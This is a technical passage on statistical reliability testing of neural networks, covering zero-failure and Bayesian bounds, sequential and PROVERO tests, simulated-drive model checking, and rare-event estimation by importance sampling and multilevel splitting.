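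Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, prefer tests that allow no failures. They propose such tests for shop software that estimates whether a customer is under age, using 60 images of minors for a failure limit of 5% and 1,500 for a limit of 0.2%. They argue that allowing failures confuses classifier errors with faults in the test set, such as poor images. This concern is reasonable for a fixed collection of photographs. With random perturbations, however, the tester can decide in the failure criterion how to treat unreadable images, and new samples are easy to generate, so a larger test that allows some failures is usually better.

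### Giving p a probability

A Bayesian analyst expresses the values of p that seemed plausible before the test as a prior distribution, usually a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. After k failures in N draws, the updated distribution is

$$p \mid k \;\sim\; \mathrm{Beta}(a+k,\; b+N-k),$$

so a and b work like failures and passes counted before the test. The 95% upper bound is the value below which 95% of this updated distribution lies.

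With a = b = 1, all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally plausible before the test. After N samples without a failure, the probability that p is at most p₀ is $1-(1-p_0)^{N+1}$. For p₀ = 10⁻³, this probability reaches 95% at 2,994 samples, one fewer than the zero-failure rule requires. Another common prior, a = b = ½, requires about 1,920. An analyst who sets a = 1 and b = 1,000, perhaps because an earlier version of the network did well, needs 1,995 new samples.

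The result means that, given the prior and the data, this network has a 95% probability of meeting the limit. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues describe ordinary confidence in much the same way, as a lower bound on the probability that the reliability statement is correct, but that interpretation requires a prior. Suppose a supplier submits many networks, of which 99% are bad (p = 0.2%) and 1% are good (p = 0.01%). In a zero-failure test with 2,995 images, about 0.25% of the bad networks and 74% of the good ones pass. Because there are so many bad networks, they still make up about a quarter of those that pass.

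Kaur avoids a full prior by calculating how much a result with no failures changes the odds between two specific values of p. After 2,995 draws without a failure, the odds of p = 0.05% against p = 0.1% rise by a factor of about 4.5. A tenfold rise takes 4,602 draws without a failure. Passing a 95% zero-failure test is therefore fairly weak evidence that a network's failure rate is half the limit.

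### What can invalidate the bound

All these calculations assume that the draws are independent. Baluta and colleagues note that this holds if the tester samples independently and the network does not carry information from one run to the next. A network that tracks signs across video frames carries information over, so the tester has to reset it before each draw. Software errors can also break independence. If ten processors each generate 300 noisy images from the same random seed, the tester counts 3,000 images but has only 300 different ones. With no failures, the correct 95% bound is about 1%, not 0.1%.

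Partial dependence is harder to notice. Suppose the tester draws 300 rotation angles and tries ten noise patterns at each. Images with the same angle tend to pass or fail together, so a sample without failures is more likely than the binomial formula predicts. Kaur describes the standard correction, which divides the number of samples by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ the correlation within a group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 3,000 images provide about as much information as 1,580 independent ones. The correction is approximate, and Kaur advises against putting the reduced number into the Clopper–Pearson formula. The simplest remedy is to draw a new angle for every image.

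Fixing the number of images in each group is less of a problem. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues call the sample-size formula a rule of thumb because they used equal numbers of images for each year of age, although the failure probability varies with age. But if the draws are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is at most what it would be if every draw had the average failure probability. The zero-failure bound therefore still holds for the average failure probability across the groups, with each group weighted by its share of the images.

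The tester also has to fix N and the permitted number of failures in advance. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 samples, sees one failure, extends the test to 4,740 in the hope of no more, and after a second failure extends it again to 6,290. Each sample size would be valid if planned from the start, but extending the test in this way raises the chance of passing a network with p = p₀ from 5% to about 9.4%. Sequential tests avoid this problem by setting limits that account for repeated looks at the data.

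Finally, the bound applies only to the network that the tester ran, and engineers often change a network after testing it. If they retrain it on test images it got wrong, the tester needs fresh samples, because the network has learned from the old ones. For smaller changes, such as storing the parameters with fewer digits so that the network fits the car's computer, *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) runs the modified network on the same noisy images as the original and uses Clopper–Pearson to bound how often their answers differ. The new network's failure probability is at most the old one's plus this rate of disagreement, and the δ values of the two bounds also add up. This helps when the original fails on, say, 10% of images and the two networks seldom disagree. It doesn't help when failures are very rare, because the tester could count the new network's failures on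 the same images directly.

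## Tests that stop as soon as the answer is clear

With a fixed sample size, the tester uses every planned draw, even if the first hundred are enough to decide. Suppose a requirement permits a violation probability of at most θ = 0.1, and a network fails on 30 of its first 100 draws. If the network's true violation probability p were 0.1, 30 or more failures would occur in less than one in ten million repetitions of those 100 draws, so the tester can reject the network at once. Estimating p precisely would take many more draws. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calculates that estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence can take 9,701 draws, even with exact binomial intervals.

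The number of draws needed to decide whether p is below θ grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between p and θ, so the test needs many more draws when the two are close. If p equals θ, no number of draws is enough to decide. A test of this kind therefore needs an interval around θ in which either answer is acceptable.

### Checking the bound until it passes

If a tester recalculates the Clopper–Pearson bound after every draw and stops once it falls below θ, the stated confidence level no longer holds. Statisticians call this procedure optional stopping. For θ = 0.1%, extending a zero-failure test twice raises the chance of passing a network whose p is barely above θ from 5% to about 9.4%. If the tester continues to about 17,000 draws, when the rule allows ten failures, the chance that the network has passed at some point is about 16%.

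The chance that the interval excludes the true failure rate p at some check keeps growing with the number of checks. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that for each of the usual intervals, including Clopper–Pearson, there are values of p that the interval is certain to exclude eventually. The observed failure rate drifts around p as draws accumulate, and if the tester keeps checking forever, it will at some check be far enough from p for the interval to exclude p.

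Drawing samples until the interval is narrow enough is a less obvious version of the same mistake. Clopper–Pearson intervals are narrower when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1, so a run that happens to have few failures stops sooner than a run with many. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of statistical tools and found that only two of the ten that choose their own sample size used a sound method for probabilities. They recommend calculating the sample size in advance for the worst case. Alternatively, the tester can use part of δ for a rough first interval and choose the final sample size from that.

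### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a check after every draw. The tester chooses two values of p, a good one, $p_g$, that the test should usually accept and a bad one, $p_b$, that it should usually reject. After N draws with k failures, the log-likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = k\,\ln\frac{p_b}{p_g} \;-\; (N-k)\,\ln\frac{1-p_g}{1-p_b}.$$

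The log-likelihood ratio Λ is positive if the results are more likely for the bad network and negative if they are more likely for the good one. Let α be the permitted chance of rejecting the good network and β the permitted chance of accepting the bad one. The tester accepts the network when Λ falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), rejects it when Λ rises to ln((1 − β)/α), and otherwise draws another sample.

With $p_g$ = 10⁻⁵, $p_b$ = 10⁻⁴ and both errors set to 5%, the limits are −2.944 and +2.944. Each pass lowers Λ by 0.00009 and each failure raises it by 2.303, so one failure cancels about 25,600 passes. The rule becomes a simple schedule:

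| Failures so far | Accept after | Reject if the latest failure came within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,715 draws | – |
| 1 | 58,300 draws | never |
| 2 | 83,900 draws | 18,500 draws |
| 3 | 109,500 draws | 44,000 draws |

The best fixed-size test with the same permitted errors takes about 63,000 draws and allows two failures. The sequential test takes about 42,000 draws on average if p = 10⁻⁵ and about 25,000 if p = 10⁻⁴. The average is highest, at about 53,000, for values of p between these two, and a single run can go well beyond 63,000 because the test has no upper limit on the number of draws.

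The tester can check the results repeatedly and still limit the chance of accepting the bad network, because the test accepts only when the results are at least 19 times as likely for the good network as for the bad one. This holds for every sequence of draws that ends in acceptance, so the bad network's total chance of acceptance is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. The exact figure in this example is 5.1%, slightly above the intended 5%, because Wald's limits are approximations. The test rejects the good network 2.4% of the time. If 5% has to be a strict maximum, the tester can lower the acceptance limit to ln 0.05, which raises the first entry in the table to 33,285 draws.

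When no failures occur, the sequential test needs 32,715 draws, more than the 29,956 of a fixed zero-failure test for the limit 10⁻⁴. But a network with p = 10⁻⁵ passes the zero-failure test only 74% of the time. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reach a similar conclusion about road tests of driver assistance systems. They think the main benefit of sequential testing is that the tester can continue after an unwanted event, whereas a failed fixed test has to start again from zero.

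They also point out that one earlier proposal for such tests misplaced the two values, using the permitted limit as the good value and something worse as the bad value. In the example, this would mean using the same schedule for a limit of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴. A network with p = 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, almost four times the limit, would then pass about 56% of the time. To keep the chance of accepting an unacceptable network below β, the bad value must be no higher than the limit, and the good value must be lower still.

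### Bounds that hold at every sample size

Wald's test gives a decision but no bound on p, and the tester has to specify an unacceptable value of p in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The tester can check it after every draw and stop for any reason, including running out of budget.

The simplest construction fixes a schedule of checks and divides δ among them, so that each check uses an ordinary bound with a higher confidence level. Kueffner and colleagues show that if the checks are evenly spaced and each check's share of δ is a fixed fraction of the previous one, the intervals never shrink to zero, however many samples the tester draws. Spacing the checks increasingly far apart and reducing the shares more slowly avoids this.

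Adaptive Hoeffding bounds hold at every sample size without such a schedule. Their margin shrinks almost as fast as the ordinary Hoeffding margin, apart from a term that grows with log log N. Zhao's list of methods includes *PRoA*, which uses such a bound for rotated and blurred images, and a 2024 method for text-to-image models that combines one with early stopping. Like the ordinary inequality, these bounds don't get tighter when the failure rate p is low, so they need many samples in that case.

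Kueffner and colleagues also describe sharper constructions based on betting. Each candidate value q has an imaginary bettor, who starts with a stake of 1 and, before every draw, divides it between "pass" and "fail" at odds that would be fair if p were q. If q is the true value, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The tester can therefore discard every q whose bettor has reached 1/δ, and the largest remaining value is an upper bound on p. Wald's ratio is the stake of a bettor who always bets as if p were one chosen alternative. In these constructions, the bettor learns from earlier draws, so the tester doesn't have to choose an alternative.

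The bettor still needs an opening guess. One version expresses it as a Beta distribution, like the priors in Bayesian analysis. With a = 1 and b = 1,000, a run without failures brings the 95% bound down to 10⁻³ after N draws, where N satisfies

$$\frac{1000}{1000+N}\,(1-0.001)^{-N} \ge 20.$$

This takes 4,741 draws, against 2,995 for the fixed zero-failure test. If one draw fails, the tester continues and reaches the same bound after about 7,200 draws. With a = b = 1, a run without failures takes about 12,400 draws. Unlike a poor Bayesian prior, a poor guess only lengthens the test and cannot make the bound false, provided the tester chooses it before sampling.

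Kueffner and colleagues applied these methods to models of decision-making systems whose transition probabilities are unknown. On average, their tool needed 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tool, although part of the gain came from a better way of choosing which actions to sample.

### PROVERO's sequence of easier questions

PROVERO, the tool that Baluta and colleagues built for neural networks, replaces one hard question with a series of easier ones. The user supplies θ, a tolerance η and δ. The tool should answer "Yes" if p is at most θ and "No" if p is above θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. Either answer is allowed if p is between those two values.

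The tool relies on a routine called TESTER, which takes two values, θ₁ and θ₂, and draws

$$N = \frac{\big(\sqrt{3\theta_1}+\sqrt{2\theta_2}\big)^2}{(\theta_2-\theta_1)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta'}$$

fresh samples, where δ′ is the error permitted in this call. It compares the observed failure rate with a cut-off between θ₁ and θ₂, and answers "Yes" if the rate is at or below the cut-off and "No" if it is above. The answer is reliable if p lies outside the interval. A wide interval needs few samples because the difference between θ₁ and θ₂ appears squared in the denominator.

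PROVERO alternates between testing a proving interval below θ, where a "Yes" shows that p is small enough, and a refuting interval above θ + η, where a "No" shows that p is too large. It ignores the other answers and halves both intervals towards θ after each unsuccessful pair of tests. If the intervals shrink to η before either test succeeds, PROVERO tests θ against θ + η directly.

In the paper's example, θ = 0.1, η = 10⁻³, δ = 0.01 and the true p is 0.3. At most about 19 calls are possible, so each gets δ′ = 0.01/19.5, or about 0.0005, and the total chance of error stays below 0.01. The printed algorithm then begins like this:

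| Call | Interval | Samples | What happens if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, proving | 0 to 0.1 | 152 | no proof |
| 2, refuting | 0.101 to 1 | 37 | "No" about one time in five |
| 3, proving | 0.05 to 0.1 | 2,110 | no proof |
| 4, refuting | 0.101 to 0.5505 | 96 | "No" about five times in six |

A run that ends at the fourth call uses about 2,400 samples, and the fifth call alone adds another 10,300, so the total depends on when the run happens to end. Baluta and colleagues give 4,246 samples for this example, compared with over 55 million for estimating p with the same tolerance.

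The comparison mainly shows how much easier the question is when p is three times the limit. A betting bound would usually settle the same example within 100 draws. PROVERO compares less well on real networks. For VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers, it used an average of 657,885 samples per photograph with θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. A fixed-size test based on exact binomial probabilities gives the same two guarantees with about 33,000 samples. PROVERO needs more because its Chernoff bounds are loose, it divides δ among many calls, and it discards the samples from each call before starting the next.

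A "Yes" rules out only values of p above θ + η, with the stated confidence, so a safety argument should quote θ + η as the bound. This matters when η is large compared with θ. In some of their experiments on small networks that classify handwritten digits, Baluta and colleagues set θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001. With those settings, a "Yes" supports the claim that p is at most 0.0011, which is eleven times θ.

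The proof of the "No" guarantee has a gap. It uses a Chernoff bound on the chance that the observed rate exceeds the true rate μ by η or more, which the paper states as $e^{-N\eta^2/(3\mu)}$ for any η between 0 and 1. The standard form of this bound requires η ≤ μ. Wide refuting intervals break that condition because the cut-off can be many times higher than θ₁.

The effect depends on θ. With θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first refuting interval runs from 0.002 to 1. TESTER draws 17 samples and returns "No" if any of them fails. A network with p = 0.001 should get a "Yes" at least 99% of the time, but it has a 1.7% chance of a failure in those 17 draws, so this call alone exceeds the permitted 1% error. With θ = 0.1 the problem is harmless, because the first refuting call requires at least 14 failures in 37 draws, and a network with p = 0.1 has only about a 6.5 in a million chance of producing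 them. A "Yes" depends on the bound for the opposite tail, which is valid here. The gap can therefore cause PROVERO to reject good networks too often, but it does not weaken a "Yes", which is the answer a safety claim would rely on.

### When each trial is a whole drive

In all the tests so far, a trial is one image. When a network steers a car, its output affects the next camera images, and a small error can either disappear or grow over the following seconds. A tester can instead treat a whole simulated drive as one trial. The drive fails if it violates a temporal property, which is a rule about the order and duration of events, such as "the car never stays below walking pace for more than three steps in a row". A small program called a monitor checks whether the rule held. Because every drive either passes or fails, the binomial formulas and sequential tests apply as before, provided the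 drives are independent of each other. The frames within a drive don't have to be independent.

This approach is called statistical model checking, and researchers first developed it for systems with too many states to analyse exhaustively. Gros and colleagues extended it to neural networks under the name deep statistical model checking. They start with a Markov decision process, a model that specifies the available actions in each state and the probability of each result, but not which action to take. The trained network chooses the action at each step (*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, 2023), so the tester can simulate complete runs and count how many meet the property. Gros and colleagues tried this on Racetrack, a simplified driving task in which a car has to reach the goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall. The network can be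 a black box (*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, 2021), but the method requires an executable formal model of everything around it.

Driving simulators can replace that model. *SENTIL* (2026), a monitoring tool, checks temporal properties of the Apollo driving software in the CARLA city simulator. One property requires the car to stay within 0.3 metres of its lane position, keep at least 5 metres from obstacles and have a 99% probability of avoiding a collision in any 10-second window. A probability like this means little without the length of time it covers, because a car that only just met the 99% requirement could collide about once every 17 minutes.

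*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which tested a neural driving controller in the MetaDrive simulator on seven routes built from straight roads, curves, intersections and roundabouts. The car meets one property, Tollgate, if it never stays below a speed threshold for more than three consecutive steps. The controller met this property in 67.5% of 1,000 drives on a straight road followed by an intersection, and in 38.2% on a route with five segments. Nobody had trained the controller to meet these properties, so the percentages illustrate the method and should not be read as an assessment of the controller's safety.

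A sequential test would have needed far fewer drives to reject this controller. If the tester treats a violation probability of 1% as acceptable and 10% as unacceptable, with a 5% chance of each type of error, Wald's test accepts after 31 drives without a violation and rejects if the second violation comes within the first 19 drives. A controller that violates the property in 32.5% of drives reaches its second violation after about six drives on average.

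Early stopping matters more here because drives take a long time to simulate. In 15 minutes, Pomalapally and colleagues could simulate 2,347 drives on the two-segment route but only 20 on the slowest route, where the simulator shuffled the order of the segments. Even if all 20 drives meet a property, the 95% upper bound on the violation probability is 14%. On another slow route, the controller met the Tollgate property in all 49 drives simulated in 15 minutes, but violated it in 2% of the 1,000 drives in the longer experiment.

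Their own remedy is to simulate each type of road segment separately and combine the results. The method records the monitor's state at the end of one segment, for example how many slow steps the car has just made, and passes it on to the next. It also reweights the drives in the next segment, because a car that has just left a roundabout arrives at a different speed and angle from one that starts there. Drives simulated for one segment can be reused in many routes. With 15 minutes per route, this gave 14.6 times as many simulated drives on average, although most covered only one segment.

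The combined estimates were usually within a few percentage points of those from complete drives. The largest difference was for a property about sustained steering on the shuffled route, where the method gave 42.6% and complete drives gave 31.0%. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this to segments whose starting conditions did not match the way cars arrived from the previous segment. Such an error doesn't shrink with more samples, and a binomial confidence bound does not include it. Their headline comparison, which gives an average deviation of 2.9 percentage points for the method and 3.9 for complete drives, also excludes it because they measured each method against its own longer run. The method is useful for quick feedback during development, but a final claim about a route should rest on complete drives.

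Testing with complete drives soon becomes impractical as the failure probability to be verified gets smaller. A zero-failure test for p ≤ 10⁻⁴ needs 29,956 drives, which at the speeds in this experiment would take about three hours on the two-segment route but more than 15 days on the shuffled one. Stopping early saves time mainly when a controller is clearly bad, because even Wald's test needs tens of thousands of drives to accept a good one at this level.

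## Estimating very small violation probabilities

In the flat-boundary example, the network starts to fail 5σ from the clean image and the violation probability p is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling then needs about 350 million draws for a relative standard error of 10%, which takes about four days at 1,000 images per second. For p = 10⁻¹⁰ it would take 32 years. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting need far fewer runs because they concentrate on images that fail or nearly fail, and then correct the estimate for this. Both methods can miss failures without any sign in the result.

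### Moving the noise to the boundary

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common and gives each input a weight. Let t be the distance, in units of σ, that the noise moves the image towards the boundary. The image fails when t ≥ 5, and under the original noise t follows a standard bell curve. If the tester shifts every noise vector by 5σ towards the boundary, the bell curve is centred on t = 5 and half of the images fail.

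The weight of an image is its density under the original noise divided by its density under the shifted noise:

$$w(t) = \frac{\varphi(t)}{\varphi(t-5)} = e^{\,12.5-5t},$$

where φ is the density of the standard bell curve. An image exactly on the boundary has a weight of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and one at t = 6 has a weight of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The tester adds up the weights of the failing images and divides by the number of draws. The expected value of the result is exactly p, because the weights cancel the change in density.

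The number of draws needed depends on how much the weights vary. If passing images are given a weight of zero, the mean squared weight is e²⁵Φ(−10), or about 6.7p², so a single draw has a variance of about 5.7p². With N draws the relative standard error is √(5.7/N), which falls to 10% at about 570 draws. Plain sampling would require about 600,000 times as many draws for the same error.

In theory, an even better distribution would produce only failing images, in proportion to their original density. Every weight would then equal p, and a single draw would be enough, but computing that weight requires knowing p already. Walter (2014) notes in *Moving Particles* that, for importance sampling in general, the best change of distribution depends on the quantity being estimated. Because a good sampling distribution is hard to construct in practice, Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy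 in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, analyse how the estimates behave when the distribution is not necessarily optimal.

### A second boundary on the other side

Suppose the network also fails in the opposite direction, at t ≤ −5.1. This adds 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the true p is 4.6 × 10⁻⁷. If a tester knows only about the first boundary and shifts the noise as before, each draw has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ of reaching the second. The 570 draws still give an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with a standard error of 10%. The 95% interval runs from about 2.3 to 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, which excludes the true value, and more draws would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

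The estimator is still unbiased, because a draw beyond the second boundary would have a weight of at least 3 × 10¹⁶, which makes up for its rarity. These weights also make the estimator's true variance about 7 × 10¹⁶ times that of plain sampling. But the tester calculates the error bar from the weights in the sample, which contains no draws from beyond the second boundary.

Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed cases where a standard choice of shifted distribution does worse than plain sampling, sometimes with infinite variance. In all of them, the rare event can happen in more than one way. Testers can't rely on the error bar to detect this problem. By a theorem quoted in R-bloggers' *importance sampling with infinite variance*, a tester who samples until the estimated variance is small enough will, with high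 probability, stop by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however badly the sampling distribution fits the original.

If the tester knows both boundaries, they can fix this by taking half of the draws from noise shifted to 5σ and half from noise shifted to −5.1σ, with weights calculated for the mixture. About 615 draws then give an estimate of 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ with a relative standard error of 10%.

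For a neural network, finding all the boundaries is the hard part. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes an attempt to do this for a very small handwritten-digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons. The algorithm finds the most likely failing image, excludes the half-space beyond it and looks for the next most likely one. Each step requires solving an optimisation problem, and the number of such images turned out to be huge.

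Many of these points may not matter. If the second boundary in the example were at 7σ instead of 5.1σ, missing it would change p by less than one part in 200,000, although the true variance would still be more than 10¹⁵ times that of plain sampling. A huge variance therefore does not prove that an estimate is wrong. This is the over-conservativeness that the paper's title refers to. But the sample looks the same whether the missed boundary is at 5.1σ or 7σ.

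Mangal and colleagues propose an algorithm that avoids missing failing regions. It first uses the network's weights to compute a set of polyhedra (regions with flat sides) that together contain every violating input. It then samples inside each polyhedron and adds up the results. A polyhedron that fits loosely may still consist mostly of passing inputs, which makes failures rare again. They presented the algorithm without experiments.

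### Making all the noise stronger

A tester who doesn't know which direction leads to failure might increase the noise in every direction. Raising the standard deviation from σ to 1.1σ makes failures beyond the 5σ boundary about ten times as common. Their probability becomes 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, so a million draws contain about three on average.

The weight of each image is now a product of 3,072 density ratios, one for each pixel value. Each ratio is close to 1, but the product is typically about 10⁻¹⁴ for a failing image and varies by a factor of several thousand from one image to the next. The expected value of the estimate equals p only because a very few images have enormous weights, and a million draws will almost certainly not include them. The estimate is therefore usually below 10⁻¹², although the true p is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Statisticians call this weight degeneracy. Shifting the mean avoided it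 because the shift changed the distribution along one direction and left the other 3,071 unchanged.

Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling for neural networks because it scales poorly with the number of inputs. Their objection also covered the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the sampling distribution in several rounds. They instead chose multilevel splitting, which keeps the original distribution and needs no importance weights.

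### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Multilevel splitting goes back to a 1951 paper by Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris on the transmission of particles, and Webb and colleagues brought it to the robustness of neural networks. The method relies on the margin s, the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one, which shows how close a passing image is to failing. The tester places levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$ between ordinary images and failures, and writes p as a product:

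$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big(s(X) \ge L_k \,\big|\, s(X) \ge L_{k-1}\big), \qquad L_0 = -\infty.$$

Each factor is large enough to estimate by counting. In the adaptive version, the algorithm chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N images from the perturbation distribution and compute the margin of each.
2. Set the next level at the margin that the best 10% of the images reach. These images are the survivors. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by 0.1.
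3. Copy survivors at random until there are N images again.
4. Change each copy through a series of small random moves, called a Markov chain. If a move would take the margin below the level, the copy stays where it is. It also refuses some moves towards less likely noise, so that the copies keep the original distribution above the level.
5. Return to step 2 with the moved images. When the level reaches 0, multiply by the share of images that fail and stop.

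With one boundary at 5σ and perfect sampling, the levels would be:

| Level | Distance t | Share of images that reach it | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 10% | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 2.33 | 10% | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 3.09 | 10% | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 3.72 | 10% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 4.26 | 10% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 4.75 | 10% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 5.00 | 29% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The moves in step 4 are essential because step 3 leaves about ten copies of each survivor, and the copies add no new information until they have moved apart. If they stay close together, the samples at the next level cover only the areas around a few images that happened to survive.

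If the network never fails in the region, the level never reaches 0 and the algorithm runs forever. Webb and colleagues therefore made the algorithm stop and return zero when the running estimate falls below a threshold. In one experiment the threshold was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

Moving the copies takes most of the computing time. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 images and 1,000 moves per level, which comes to about 60 million network runs in the 5σ example. With perfect sampling, the standard error would be about 7.5%. Plain sampling needs about 620 million runs for the same accuracy, only about ten times as many. Splitting has a much larger advantage at smaller probabilities. At p = 10⁻¹², it needs about twice as many runs as in the 5σ example, while plain sampling needs about 150,000 times as many as it did there.

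### Tests on networks with known failures

Webb and colleagues ran splitting on all 500 properties of the collision-detection network, which has six inputs and decides whether the paths of two cars will cross. Formal methods had proved 328 of these properties, and the other 172 can be violated. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172 violable properties, including the 8 that plain sampling missed, and returned zero for the other 328. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for ten billion plain draws. The two methods agreed closely for the properties with larger p.

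They then tested image classifiers, where sampling above a level is harder. For a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 photographs have about four times as many input values and required more moves. On a network with about two million parameters, each splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, and an hour of plain sampling gave similar values wherever failures were common enough for it to detect. For the smallest probabilities, which plain sampling could not check, the main evidence of accuracy is that the estimates stopped changing as the number of moves increased.

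Another experiment measured a network's robustness during training meant to make it provably robust to perturbations of up to 0.1 of the pixel range. Robustness to perturbations of 0.2 also improved, but robustness to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds of training. The proof method ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3, so it could not have shown these changes.

### Replacing one image at a time

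Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities*, developed a version that removes only the worst image at each step. They wanted to check manufacturers' claims that digital watermarks, hidden marks that let a disc player recognise copied films, had a false alarm probability of 10⁻¹². Checking this by plain sampling would take about a trillion draws.

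In this "last particle" method, the level is the lowest margin among the N images. The algorithm replaces the image that has it with a new one drawn from above the level, and multiplies the running estimate by 1 − 1/N. If all N images fail after M replacements, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)^{M}.$$

If every replacement is an exact, independent draw from above the level, M follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). For p = 10⁻¹⁰, a single image needs about 23 replacements on average to reach a failure, whereas plain sampling needs ten billion draws. The Poisson distribution also gives an approximate 95% interval:

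$$\hat p\,\exp\!\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\hat p)}{N}}\right).$$

With 1,000 images and an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰, the interval runs from 0.74 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.35 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about ±30%. The algorithm makes about 23,000 replacements. At 20 moves each, the setting that Walter uses, these take about 460,000 network runs, or less than eight minutes at 1,000 images per second. Plain sampling would need almost 14 years for the same accuracy.

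*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turned the method into a pass-or-fail test for neural networks. The tester chooses a critical probability and a permitted error, and the algorithm calculates a maximum number of steps. If the level is still below 0 after that many steps, the network passes. With two images, a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a permitted error of 1%, the maximum is 64 steps. At 40 moves per step, this takes about 2,600 network runs, compared with 46 billion for a zero-failure test at the same confidence level.

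A sample this small makes the test coarse. Even with perfect sampling, a network needs a p of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ to pass nine times out of ten. With 20 images and a maximum of 512 steps, a p of about 2 × 10⁻¹² is enough. Two images are therefore enough for screening networks far better than required, but not for measuring p.

Tit and colleagues compared the test with a verification tool on 225 questions about aircraft collision avoidance, using a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. The test passed all 107 cases that the tool had proved. It also passed 9 of the 112 cases that the tool had disproved. Tit and colleagues attribute these 9 to a critical probability that was not low enough, which would mean failing inputs make up less than 10⁻⁵⁰ of the region.

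This is hard to believe unless the failing inputs form an extremely thin set. The networks have five inputs, and a five-dimensional cube that fills 10⁻⁵⁰ of the region has sides of 10⁻¹⁰ of each input's range. Ordinary 32-bit numbers can't represent such small differences over most of the range. The simpler explanation is that two images with 40 moves per step never reached the failing inputs. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions, but they would also agree if they had all missed the same region.

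### Using the network's gradient

These methods make random moves, and in thousands of dimensions few of them lead towards a failure. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, use the gradient of the margin, which shows how to change each pixel to bring the image closer to failing. To compute the gradient, the tester needs access to the model itself, not only to its outputs.

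A sharp level gives the gradient nothing to act on, because an image is either above it or below it. The new method replaces levels with a gradual preference for images close to failure. Let V(x) be the shortfall from failure, which is −s(x) for a passing image and 0 for a failing one. Each stage samples images with a density proportional to

$$q(x)\,e^{-\beta V(x)},$$

where q is the original density. At β = 0 this is the original distribution, and as β grows it approaches the distribution of failing images alone. The algorithm increases β in steps and multiplies the estimated ratios between successive stages, much as splitting multiplies the shares of survivors. The moves follow the gradient with some added randomness, and an accept-or-reject rule keeps the distribution correct.

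In an MNIST experiment where p was about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, ordinary splitting needed at least 500 moves per level to reach this value, while the gradient version needed about ten. With fewer moves, ordinary splitting gave estimates that were too low by orders of magnitude. For ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet photos, the gradient version estimated p at 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, or about one failure in 90 million images. Ordinary splitting returned zero, even with many images and moves.

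The true p was unknown for the trained networks, so the reference values for MNIST came from a much longer run of the gradient method itself, which weakens these comparisons. On a linear model with a known p of 10⁻¹², the gradient methods were clearly more accurate than the others, which supports the ranking. A billion plain draws for the ResNet-18 image would have provided an independent check, since they should contain about 11 failures.

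The errors in these experiments mostly made the network look safer than it was. Tit and colleagues explain that rare-event estimates tend to be too low in most runs and much too high in a few. For example, if the true violation probability is p, a method that returns zero in 99 runs out of 100 and 100p in the other is unbiased, but an engineer who ran it once would almost certainly conclude that the network never fails.

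### Testing the assumptions behind the interval

The ±30% interval assumes that the margin has a continuous distribution, so that ties do not occur. A tester can accidentally violate this assumption by computing margins from class probabilities, because the probabilities for many images may round to exactly 1. Computing margins from the raw scores avoids the problem.

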